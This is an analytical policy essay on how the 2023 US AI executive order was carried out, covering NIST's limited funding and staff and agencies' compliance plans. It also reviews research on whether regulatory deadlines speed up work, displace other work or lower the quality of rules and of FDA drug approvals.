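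NIST would also have needed time to hire staff with the new money. It expected the 44 new positions to supply the equivalent of only 33 full-time workers in the first year, because it assumed they would be vacant for a quarter of it. Congress did not provide the increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) reported a flat research budget for 2025, with $10 million for AI again coming from within it.

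Lack of time and lack of money are hard to separate as explanations. With 270 days, NIST had to use people it already employed, could hire quickly or could persuade to help. A two-year deadline would have given Congress time to pay for the work, though it declined to do so for 2025.

In its funding request, NIST forecast that with the increase it would evaluate three AI benchmarks on new testbeds in 2025 and 12 a year by 2029, and that without it, it would evaluate none in any year. NIST had an incentive to make the second forecast look bleak, but that forecast fits the lack of new experiments in the documents NIST produced under the order.

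NIST released its main documents by the July 2024 deadline despite a shortage of money, although the testing guidelines were a draft. In May, its director, Laurie Locascio, had told the House Science Committee that the agency was "on target to meet all" of the order's deadlines, but that it would be "very, very tough" to go on developing guidelines and evaluating models without more funds, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). The shortage is therefore more likely to have reduced what NIST put into the documents than to have delayed them.

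The poor state of NIST's buildings probably mattered less. Locascio's written testimony in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* described power failures at a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, and roof leaks that had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. She cited a National Academies estimate that about 63 percent of NIST's research facilities fell short of federal standards. These problems disrupt laboratory measurement, but writing a guide to managing AI risks is mostly desk work. Building work did compete with AI for money, though. NIST's 2025 request included $178.3 million to modernize one radiation laboratory, nearly four times the increase it wanted for AI.

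### Borrowed knowledge and new hires

Agencies made up for some of the shortage by asking outsiders for help. Stanford HAI counted seven requests for information or comments in the first 90 days. Issuing a request takes little work, but someone has to read the replies, and the Stanford researchers warned that agencies would soon have to turn vast amounts of information into rules and guidance. Companies and trade groups with policy staff are also the most likely to reply.

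NIST set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, research groups and civil society organizations to work with the AI Safety Institute. Members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models the institute's guidelines covered. Industry sources told Axios that the $1,000 fee for companies to join was meant to offset costs. If 200 organizations had paid it, NIST would have raised $200,000, or 2 percent of the institute's $10 million. The consortium was valuable because it gave NIST access to expertise it could not have hired in the time available, but it also involved companies with an interest in the result more closely in the work.

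In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They asked how it would choose the recipients and questioned whether work in the field was rigorous enough. Choosing recipients well was difficult in the time available, because careful competitions for research grants take months and NIST's guidelines were due in seven months.

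Agencies can also borrow staff from one another or, under a law on temporary assignments, from universities and nonprofit organizations. IFP considers borrowed staff a useful stopgap but too few to support even a minimal institute. There appears to be no public count of the people NIST borrowed for its work on the order.

To ease the staff shortage, the order set up a government-wide hiring drive called the "AI talent surge". The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, gave agencies direct-hire authority for AI specialists, which let them skip some of the usual steps in choosing among applicants. It also recruited a pool of data scientists from which several agencies could hire. Two existing programs that bring technologists into government, the U.S. Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, gave priority to AI specialists.

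Stanford HAI marked the hiring drive as in progress in February 2024 because nobody outside government knew its scale. In July the White House reported more than 200 hires. More than 50 federal bodies had to lead tasks under the order, so an even split would have given each about four people. Many of them would have arrived after the early deadlines.

Pay was one obstacle to hiring. The most senior computer scientists in NIST's 2025 request would have earned about $164,000 a year, and Chloe Autio, a consultant who works with agencies and companies, told Axios that agencies already struggled to attract Silicon Valley engineers.

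### What other work waited

Locascio told the committee that after the 2024 cuts NIST had stopped hiring and filling vacancies. It paused an expansion of its standards programs and work on new standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological measurement. Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, adds that NIST reduced its number of students and postdoctoral researchers. The committee's chair, Frank Lucas, praised the AI work but feared that new duties would distract NIST from its core programs.

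Locascio blamed these delays on the budget, not the order, but the order probably contributed. NIST's research budget fell by $33.3 million, and the institute could take up to $10 million of what remained. NIST's other research therefore had up to $43.3 million less, and the institute was responsible for at most 23 percent of that reduction.

There is little evidence about agencies other than NIST. No agency appears to have published a list of the work it postponed to meet the order's deadlines. Most agencies failed to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which may reflect a shortage of staff or money, but agencies neglect audit recommendations for many reasons.

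### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

The widest evidence on resources comes from *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that Stanford researchers wrote with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The paper examines how 266 agencies and subagencies had responded by 20 October 2024 to the order and to M-24-10, OMB's memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and, within 180 days, publish either a plan for complying with the memorandum or a statement that they did not use the kinds of AI it covered.

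Only 80 of the 266 agencies (30 percent) had publicly named an AI officer. The true share covered by one is probably higher, since some agencies may have told OMB but not the public, and many subagencies relied on their parent department's officer. Among the 35 largest agencies, 33 had named one.

Most of these officers had another job. Seventy-one of the 80 (89 percent) were already senior officials, often the agency's chief information officer, and only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government. Forty-five had identifiable technology experience outside government, but few of those had worked mainly on AI. In anonymous interviews, AI officers attributed the double roles to tight deadlines and limited budgets. Wang and colleagues doubted that time was the whole reason, because agencies had known about the requirement for about a year by the time of the study.

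Budgets for AI work were small. Only 94 of the 266 agencies (35 percent) mentioned AI activities in their 2025 budget requests, and 60 gave them a separate line. The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its digital and AI office. Other agencies that requested money for their AI officer's operations asked for an average of $270,000. That is less than the cost of one technical specialist at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, which IFP estimates at about $350,000 a year with overhead. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, called AI governance "broadly unfunded" in its compliance plan.

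Agencies still did much better than they had under a 2019 order, when only 5 of 40 published the plans it called for. This time, 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published a plan or statement by October, though not all on time.

| Published a plan or statement | By the deadline | Within weeks after it | Not by 20 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 major departments and agencies | 19 (79%) | 5 | 0 |
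| 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 staff | 3 (27%) | 3 | 5 |

Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 28 reported barriers to using AI responsibly, including shortages of money, expertise and computing infrastructure. Thirty-seven described a body to govern their use of AI. Twenty-five had written internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 had set up specific safeguards for it, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies satisfy the rules without making real changes, and blamed short reporting deadlines and a narrow focus on risk management.

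### Telling short money from short time

If money was the main limit, well-funded agencies should have done better work than poorly funded ones under the same deadline, and extra time alone should not have helped the poorly funded ones much. If time was the main limit, both should have fallen short in similar ways, and an extension should have helped both.

The compliance plans suggest that money mattered, since the major departments were nearly three times as likely as the smaller agencies to publish theirs on time. But the comparison includes only 11 smaller agencies, and size is a rough measure of funds. Small agencies may also have had less AI to report on and less attention from the White House.

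The infrastructure risk assessments are evidence against a link between resources and quality. None of the agencies that wrote them, from the Defense Department to the Environmental Protection Agency, evaluated the level of risk. The Defense Department's AI budget evidently did not help, although the office with that budget may not have written the assessment. The agencies' common template and the lack of data explain the failure better than money or time.

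In a Stanford study, Wang and colleagues scored the compliance plans on 18 criteria and published their findings for each agency. Fifteen of the 24 major departments and agencies had requested money for their AI officer, so a researcher could check whether those 15 wrote fuller plans than the other nine. But a request doesn't show that an agency had the money, and fiscal 2025 began a week after the plans were due, so any difference would mainly show which agencies cared more about AI. It would be better to compare the number of people who worked on each plan, but agencies have not published those numbers.

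Following one agency over time avoids the differences between agencies, but it can separate the effects of time and money only if the two changed separately. The AI Safety Institute's testing guidelines improved between July 2024 and January 2025, but the institute had six more months and probably more staff, so either could explain the improvement. If Congress had approved NIST's 44 proposed positions, later guidelines with similar deadlines would have shown what the extra people added. But Congress left the research budget flat, and Trump had already revoked the order that set the deadlines.

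## Do deadlines make agencies act faster?

The tasks in the 2023 order are too few and too varied to show how much the deadlines sped agencies up. Federal regulations offer better evidence, because Congress has set deadlines for thousands of them and left many others without one. Researchers have compared the two groups using the Unified Agenda, a regular government-wide list of the rules that agencies are working on. Their results suggest that deadlines save some time on average, although agencies miss about half of the deadlines and sometimes save time by skipping public comment or delaying other work.

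### Why Congress sets dates

Congress delegates decisions to agencies because they know more about the subject than legislators do. For the same reason, Congress can rarely specify in advance what a good rule would contain, but it can always set a deadline. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats control over timing as an obvious substitute for control over content.

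Timing also matters to politicians because majorities don't last. In *A Race for the Regs*, MacDonald and McGrath (2019) describe two risks for lawmakers who leave decisions to an agency. The agency may depart from what they wanted, or a new majority may push it in another direction after the next election. A deadline reduces the second risk because undoing a finished rule is harder than shaping one that hasn't been written.

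In a study of laws from 1995 to 2014, the two researchers found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines for rules when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster under one-party control, and faster still when a rule had a deadline. Stanford HAI suspected that the 2023 order's one-year dates were similarly meant to get work done before an election, which would mean they had little to do with how long the work takes.

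### How many days a deadline saves

Deadlines generally speed agencies up, but Gersen and O'Connell describe the effect as modest. In a letter to OMB from about 2009, they gave the average number of days between an agency's published proposal and its final rule, for rules proposed between 1983 and 2008.

| Completed rules | Days with a statutory or court deadline | Days without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
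| All, proposed 1983–2008 | 437.3 | 454.5 | 17.2 (4%) |
| Significant, proposed 1995–2008 | 487.3 | 508.0 | 20.7 (4%) |
| Routine, proposed 1995–2008 | 310.8 | 395.1 | 84.3 (21%) |

These are plain averages, so they could overstate or understate the effect of deadlines. Commerce Department rules took 175 days on average and Labor Department rules 599, so the result depends partly on which agencies had the deadlines. Congress also tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which take longer anyway. That probably makes the effect look smaller in the first row, which mixes significant and routine rules.

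The averages also cover only the rules that agencies finished. *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Lavertu and Yackee, 2014) found that, among rules proposed over ten years, agencies were more likely to finish those with statutory deadlines. If an agency completes a slow rule only because of its deadline, that rule makes rules with deadlines look slower on average. But the study also found that agencies overshot their own published target dates by more when a rule had a deadline. One likely reason is that an agency can hardly announce a target later than the statutory deadline, even if it doubts it can meet that deadline.

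Measuring an agency's speed from the date it proposes a rule leaves out the time spent before then. In 2007, OMB took an average of 71 days to review proposals for the most economically important rules, and 292 days for one of them. At the average pace, an agency told to propose such a rule within 90 days would have 19 days to write it. Deadlines may also have their largest effect before the proposal. The 2023 order's 90-day limit, for instance, seems to have prompted Commerce to propose its long-delayed rule on cloud customers.

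### Rules that take effect before public comment

Ordinarily, an agency publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and then publishes a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later. With an interim final rule, the agency publishes a binding rule first and asks for comments afterwards. It normally promises to answer significant comments in a later final rule and make any changes needed. To skip the proposal, an agency usually has to find "good cause", meaning that the ordinary procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

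Gersen and O'Connell found a link between deadlines and interim final rules. A statutory deadline gives an agency a ready justification for issuing such a rule, and according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), agencies tend to cite "impracticable" as the reason when a rule has a statutory deadline. In 2013, for example, the Education Department used an interim final rule to change its student loan rules because it could not finish the ordinary procedure before changes in the law took effect. Many courts accept a missed procedural step when a statute sets a deadline, and some also review the substance less strictly. Gersen and O'Connell warn that agencies may therefore avoid public comment on purpose.

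GAO examined 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first proposing them. Agencies asked for comments on all but one. They later finalized 52 of the rules and showed in 49 of those that they had considered the comments. They never finalized the other 64 (55 percent), so the public got no formal reply. The pandemic probably inflated that share. Nearly half of the rules responded to COVID-19, and 30 of them were for a single temporary loan program that may not have needed a permanent rule.

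The averages in the table above leave out most interim final rules, because these have no proposal to count from. Deadlines may therefore speed agencies up by more than those figures suggest, but with less consultation. Agencies working under the 2023 order mostly met deadlines with proposals and drafts instead, which kept the public comment but left the text unfinished.

### How often agencies miss the date

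Agencies miss statutory deadlines slightly more often than they meet them. Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015), a study for the think tank R Street Institute, draws on more than 4,320 deadlines from the Unified Agenda, of which 2,684 had usable information. Agencies met 47.4 percent of those 2,684 between 1995 and 2014.

The count is generous to agencies in some ways. Atherley treated an interim final rule as a finished rule and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when dates were imprecise. He also left out entries with no clear dates, which may include rules that agencies never issued. But a rule issued a day late counts the same as one issued five years late.

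The success rate varied a lot from year to year. Agencies met more than 70 percent of the 188 deadlines due in 2000, but less than 35 percent of the 180 due in 2011, so the number of deadlines doesn't explain the drop. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which required hundreds of complex new rules. Democrats passed both laws in 2010, while they controlled Congress and the presidency. In this case, the hurry that MacDonald and McGrath describe seems to have produced deadlines that agencies could not meet.

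The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met 64.5 percent of its deadlines, while the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met about 40 percent.

In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) treat lateness as a management problem, using every rule with a statutory deadline listed between 1995 and 2012. Officials have more rules to write than they can finish, so they arrange the work within the limits of political feasibility and agency capacity. As a result, some rules come late and some never appear. On this account, a missed deadline can be a deliberate decision about priorities, and tighter deadlines would not remove either limit.

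Some deadlines were impossible to meet from the start. Mastrodimos gives the example of a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process the Energy Department's license application, which arrived in 2008, but then repeatedly failed to fund the work, and the commission missed its deadline. By 2012 the department had about $25 million left for a process it expected to cost $14 million a month.

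Agencies are much better at meeting deadlines set by courts. Atherley found that they met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 such deadlines. The obvious explanation is that courts have more power to enforce a date, but their dates may also be more realistic. In one case over a toxic chromium compound, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) negotiated two dates with the groups suing it and met both. Court deadlines also fall mostly on the EPA and the Interior Department, which have long experience with them.

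### Work that deadlines push aside

Suppose an agency has enough staff to write one of two rules this year. Its experts believe a rule on a common chemical would prevent more illness than a rule on product labels, but only the labeling rule has a deadline. The agency delays the chemical rule to finish the labeling rule on time, and does less good than it could have.

Biber (2008), in *The Importance of Resource Allocation in Administrative Law*, bases a theory of court review on this scarcity of staff and money, arguing that judges have to balance an agency's freedom to allocate its resources against Congress's explicit commands. Alden Abbott, who opposed statutory and court deadlines, pointed out in 1987 that displacement can also happen within a single rule. According to Porat's summary in *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, Abbott argued that an agency facing a court deadline will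 concentrate on the issue raised by the people suing. For instance, if states sue because an energy standard for furnaces is too weak, officials may study its strictness and neglect its effect on competition among manufacturers.

The law also gives agencies a reason to put work with deadlines first. According to legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule, agencies may put off decisions because they lack resources, unless Congress has set a deadline. Courts also give agencies more leeway when a statute sets no date, so an agency that is short of staff can delay work without a deadline at little legal risk.

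The 84-day gap for routine rules could mean that agencies finished rules with deadlines sooner, or that they finished rules without deadlines later because they had moved staff to the rules that had them. Agencies would have become faster overall only in the first case. With a fixed number of staff, both probably happened.

Direct evidence that deadlines delay other work is patchy. When several states sued the EPA over missed deadlines, the agency told a federal court that it lacked the resources to move faster, partly because other courts had ordered it to finish other overdue rules. The EPA had an incentive to overstate its constraints, but a judge in a separate case noted that courts had already ordered it to complete rules for 33 categories of pollution source by mid-2020. Porat cites research by Carpenter and Grimmer, who found that the FDA delayed other work to meet its deadlines. For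 the 2023 order, the best evidence is NIST's decision to pause some of its standards programs, which its director blamed on the budget.

### Agencies that would otherwise stall

Displacing an agency's other work does harm only if the agency's own priorities were better than the ones Congress or a court imposed, and that isn't always true. In July 1993, a labor union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OSHA to tighten its limits on hexavalent chromium, which is dangerous to inhale. OSHA began work on a rule but then did little for nearly a decade. A lawsuit over the delay failed after it was filed in 1997, but another succeeded in 2002. OSHA issued its final rule in February 2006, by the date agreed in a settlement a little over three years earlier.

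Biber accepts that enforcing deadlines can seriously disrupt an agency's plans, but argues that courts should still enforce explicit duties. People who benefit from regulation are often poorly placed to organize, monitor an agency and lobby it. If courts let agencies ignore clear commands, these people lose one of their few tools.

The Endangered Species Act gives the Fish and Wildlife Service fixed periods to answer petitions to protect a species. The group WildEarth Guardians sued over missed dates so often that the agency negotiated a work plan with it. Atherley thinks this deadline works well because it let outsiders do the oversight that Congress has little time for. The drawback is that whoever sues gets priority. Mastrodimos cites a GAO count of 141 deadline suits involving 1,441 species between 2005 and 2015.

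Whether a deadline helps depends on why the agency is slow. Porat, drawing on Biber, separates agencies that lack the time or money to act from those that have both and choose not to. A deadline can push the second group to act but mostly strains the first. OMB's AI guidance, which GAO found still missing in December 2023, and the cloud rule both fit the argument for deadlines fairly well. NIST was already working on generative AI before Biden signed the order, so its deadline probably affected when it published more than whether it did the work.

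### Deadlines set by a president

There is much less research on deadlines in executive orders. Mastrodimos attributes this to how rarely anyone litigates them. In their letter, Gersen and O'Connell wrote that it was unclear whether deadlines imposed by OMB would speed up rules any further.

Deadlines in executive orders should also displace other work, because staff will move to dated work whoever set the date. The findings on lateness apply less well to these orders. Courts don't enforce a president's deadlines, but a president can dismiss the head of a department, which Congress can do only by impeachment. An administration also sets deadlines for officials it chose, so it has less resistance to overcome at the top. The tasks differ too, since about four-fifths of the statutory deadlines Atherley scored required a final rule, while the 2023 order mostly called for reports, guidance and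 proposals. The 47 percent success rate is therefore a poor benchmark for agencies' much better record under the order.

Political scientists have studied whether agencies carry out executive orders, regardless of deadlines. Joshua Kennedy traced orders through ten agencies in *'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen* and found that agencies did not always implement them. In LSE's *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014), he reported that an agency was much more likely to act if the order named it and asked for a formal rule, and if the agency's head shared the president's politics. Biden's 2023 AI order usually named the responsible agency, and he had appointed most of the agency heads, but the order seldom asked for a final rule. Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, also judge implementation by whether a final rule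 appeared. Nearly everything agencies produced under the 2023 order would not count by that measure.

Agencies may influence the deadlines that presidents set for them. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, Rudalevige found that agencies outside the president's own office wrote 44 to 49 percent of executive orders almost entirely by themselves. An agency that helps write an order can ask for a date it knows it can meet. Abbott argued in 1987 that letting agencies set their own deadlines would cost less than having Congress impose them. Deadlines that agencies choose should be more realistic, but for the same reason they may not make anyone work faster.

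For comparison, about half of the orders and memoranda President Trump issued in his first months in office set timed tasks, most often with 90 or 180 days, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The Intercept's *Trump Assigned Himself an Awful Lot of Homework That Isn't Getting Done* (2017) counted 88 tasks due that year, 27 of them by mid-June. In July, The Intercept's *Donald Trump Keeps Missing His Own Deadlines* (2017) called compliance "scattershot at best". One order gave the commerce secretary and the budget director 60 days to produce a plan on buying American goods, and they issued their memo 13 days late.

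Journalists made these counts within six months of the inauguration, and nobody seems to have repeated them later in the term. Agencies may also have done some of the missing work without publicizing it. The Washington Examiner could not tell whether agencies had met several of the deadlines, because the administration had drawn little attention to the results. Trump's agencies had similar deadlines to Biden's, and courts were no more likely to enforce them, but the Biden White House published a list of finished tasks as each major deadline passed.

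## Do deadlines lower the quality of official work?

Drug approvals provide the best evidence on whether deadlines lower quality, because later withdrawals and safety warnings show which decisions turned out badly. Researchers who study official documents have mostly scored the economic analyses that agencies attach to major regulations, but those scores measure procedural quality, not whether an agency's conclusions were correct.

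### Approvals just before a deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Then Congress let it collect fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers, and in exchange the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews within a set time. It had six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard drugs. After 1997 the standard deadline was ten months. If the FDA fell short, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff.

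*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved near the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a severe new warning.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If, for illustration, manufacturers withdrew 2 percent of the drugs approved at other times, the odds of withdrawal would be 2 to 98. Odds 5.5 times as high would be 11 to 98, a withdrawal rate of about 10 percent.

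The confidence interval around that estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.3 to 27.8. In the example, that covers withdrawal rates from 2.6 percent to 36 percent. The interval for severe warnings, 1.2 to 20.5, is nearly as wide. Both events are rare, so each estimate depends on a small number of drugs. Both intervals only narrowly exclude an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

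Within months, FDA officials Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008) challenged the finding's robustness in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it. Nardinelli and Lanthier also co-wrote a 2017 study, led by Andreas Schick, that cast further doubt on it. The FDA had a reputation to protect, but the objection is serious because the numbers are so small that moving two or three withdrawn drugs from one group to the other could change the estimate a good deal.

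In 2012, Carpenter published another study of the subject, with different co-authors, a longer period and more statistical checks. Carpenter and colleagues first studied timing, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and 12 times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it, although approvals fell off less sharply after the tenth month. That move is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

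They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval.

| Problem after approval | Drugs studied | Ratio, near deadline to other times | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 337 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New severe warning on the label | 337 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts | 247 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a form of the drug | 337 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

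All the ratios compare odds except the one for safety alerts, which compares the number of alerts per drug. The intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors. The last result is not statistically significant and is the weakest measure of safety, because companies often drop products that sell badly. The other three results all suggest more harm, but the interval for withdrawals is at least as wide as in 2008.

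Deadlines may not be the cause. A drug with a worrying trial result may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline, and then cause trouble later however carefully the FDA handled it. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of existing treatments. They also matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times. The results varied somewhat between methods, but none of the checks showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. These adjustments cannot account for a reviewer's private doubts about a particular drug. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably among the hardest to judge, and including them should have made near-deadline drugs look safer.

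The National Science Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and an ethics center at Harvard funded the study, and none of them had an obvious stake in the result.

These findings suggest that something goes wrong when reviewers are trying to finish by a particular day. They don't show that short reviews are worse than long ones, because a drug approved in the sixth month had a longer review than one approved in the fourth.

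### What reviewers had less time for

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the last stage of the review, when the FDA settles the label, which gives doctors the doses, the dangers and the patients who should not take the drug. The agency may also consult a committee of outside experts at this stage. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors were concerned that deadlines encouraged staff to "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process".

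Some evidence suggests that the FDA consulted outside experts less under deadlines. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to have gone before an advisory committee. Drugs approved just before a deadline also seemed less likely to have gone before one than drugs approved at other times, but that difference was significant in only one of two statistical models. Missing a committee meeting probably affected a drug's label, since experts discussed the label at all 26 meetings on new drugs that the researchers examined from 2008, usually in some depth.

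Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, offer a mathematical account of why hurry should produce errors. In their model, a regulator watches evidence about a product arrive over time, some of it on how well the product works and some on rare accidents. The regulator starts with an uncertain estimate of the product's quality, and the uncertainty (the variance of the estimate) after *t* months is:

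1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

Here *s* is the initial uncertainty and *σ*² measures how noisy the evidence is. If *s* is 1 and *σ*² is 6, the uncertainty falls to 0.5 after six months, 0.33 after a year and 0.25 after 18 months. Each extra month reduces the uncertainty, but by less than the month before.

In a theoretical model of product approval, a deadline gives the regulator a bonus for deciding on time or a penalty for deciding late. A regulator who wants the bonus accepts weaker evidence and so approves more bad products. The error rate rises with the size of the bonus, often exponentially. Deadlines also make decisions faster on average but can make their timing less predictable. The model implies that the consequences of lateness matter as much as the number of days allowed. It also assumes that approvals are hard to reverse.

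### The December surge

Regulators also hurry to meet dates that no law has set. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers thousands of drug approvals since 1980 in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of them, more than double the average for any other month. American approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals in the Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday surge appeared in countries that don't celebrate that holiday.

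None of these regulators appears to have had a formal target for the end of the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September. Cohen and colleagues concluded that officials were finishing pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than similar drugs approved in the same year. The evidence is stronger for Europe than for the United States, where the difference is only marginally significant once the researchers compare drugs for the same disease and year. In the United States, when December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, reports per December drug rose by about 10 percent.

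The researchers tested several other explanations:

- Popular drugs attract more reports simply because more people take them, but adjusting for the size of the American market did not remove the effect.
- Regulators might save difficult cases for the end of the year, but December drugs were no more novel, either in their chemistry or in how they work.
- Companies might time their applications to get a lax review. The researchers worked out when the FDA would have decided each application if it had kept to its schedule, and drugs due in December caused no more problems than others.

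These checks make the December study more convincing on one point than the studies of formal deadlines. The review of a difficult drug may be more likely to end near its own deadline, but there is no obvious reason it would be more likely to end near Thanksgiving.

Cohen and colleagues also estimated the number of deaths involved. About 77 drugs a year received approval in December in the United States and the European Union, and an ordinary drug had about 1,200 adverse reports. An extra 20 percent comes to about 18,500 reports a year. About 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. These estimates are rough because they treat every reported death as caused by the drug, when a report shows only that someone suspected a link.

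The researchers did not conclude that rushed approvals do more harm than good. The data on adverse effects don't cover the patients who benefited, and if regulators are usually too cautious, a looser review gets useful drugs to patients sooner. But even then, it would make little sense to loosen the standard only in December. They suggested capping the number of approvals in any one month and re-examining rushed approvals in the new year.

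### Scoring the analysis behind regulations

A regulatory impact analysis, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that agencies attach to major rules, is more like an AI policy report than a drug approval is. Specialists write it on a schedule, often with incomplete evidence, and outsiders can read it.

Much of the research on these analyses uses scores from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that describes itself as a source for "market-oriented ideas". Its reviewers gave each analysis between zero and five points on each of a set of criteria, for a maximum of 60. Zero meant no relevant content and five meant a reasonably complete treatment with some best practices. The criteria fall into three groups worth 20 points each:

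- *Openness* covers how clear and well documented the analysis is.
- *Analysis* covers how well it identifies the problem, the desired outcomes, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits.
- *Use* covers whether the agency explained how the analysis affected its decision and planned to check the results later.

Some legal scholars object that this kind of scoring may reward numbers and formality instead of good reasoning. Ellig and Fike, in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, reply that the criteria come from OMB's own guidance, which outside experts reviewed, and that qualitative analysis could earn partial credit. Their defense is fair, but a high score still means only that an analysis is complete. The studies by Jerry Ellig and his co-authors all use the Mercatus scores, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

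Some of the worst scores went to rules under the 2010 Affordable Care Act. Several of its provisions took effect three, six or nine months after it passed, and agencies issued eight major rules that year without proposing them first. *Beware the Rush to Presumption, Part C* (Conover and Ellig, 2012) reports that the best of the eight scored 25 out of 60, while major rules that told people or companies what to do averaged about 32 in 2008–2010. None of the eight analyses put a dollar value on the benefits. The analysis of a $5 billion subsidy for early retirees' insurance did not consider that some employers would have kept insuring their retirees anyway, which made the program look more effective. The analysis of the rule that let people stay on their parents' insurance until age 26 did not consider using the tax authorities' existing definition of a dependent.

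Conover and Ellig blame the deadlines, but also the fact that the White House had made most of the important decisions before agency economists began their analysis. They give three reasons why this would weaken the analysis. OMB normally checks the analysis and can send a rule back, but it could not credibly threaten to send back one of the president's main achievements. Economists put the most effort into questions whose answers might still change a decision. They may also face pressure to justify whatever their superiors have already decided.

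### Separating deadlines from politics

*Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* (Ellig and Conover, 2014) tried to separate the two influences by comparing 124 major rules from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations. Thirteen were interim final rules, which take effect before public comment. These were the eight health rules and five homeland security rules from the years after the September 11 attacks. The table shows averages from the paper's appendices, scored out of 20 on the analysis group of criteria only.

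| Type of rule | Number | Average score | Average days of OMB review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final | 13 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary proposal | 111 | 8.9 | 52.4 |
| With a statutory deadline | 39 | 6.8 | 40.6 |
| Without a statutory deadline | 85 | 9.3 | 51.8 |
| Presidential priority | 27 | 6.1 | 29.2 |
| Not a presidential priority | 97 | 9.2 | 53.6 |
| Sets spending or revenue | 42 | 4.6 | 33.9 |
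| Tells people or companies what to do | 82 | 10.5 | 55.7 |

Rules with statutory deadlines scored 2.5 points, or about a quarter, lower than rules without them. But spending rules scored 5.9 points lower than rules that direct people's behavior. If Congress sets deadlines more often for spending rules, that alone could explain much of the 2.5-point difference.

Ellig and Conover looked only at the 82 rules that direct behavior and adjusted for subject, agency and administration. Interim final rules had significantly worse analysis in all five versions of their comparison, even after adjusting for how much choice Congress had left the agency. Statutory deadlines had no significant effect in any version, although they came close in one. Ellig and Conover concluded that the low scores came from presidential priorities and very tight deadlines acting together, not from either alone.

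The conclusion is plausible, but nearly all the evidence comes from thirteen rules in two unusual episodes, and their subjects, health insurance and airport security, differ from others in many ways. The finding that ordinary deadlines had no detectable effect is better supported because dozens of rules had such deadlines, though many of those deadlines may have been long enough to do no harm.

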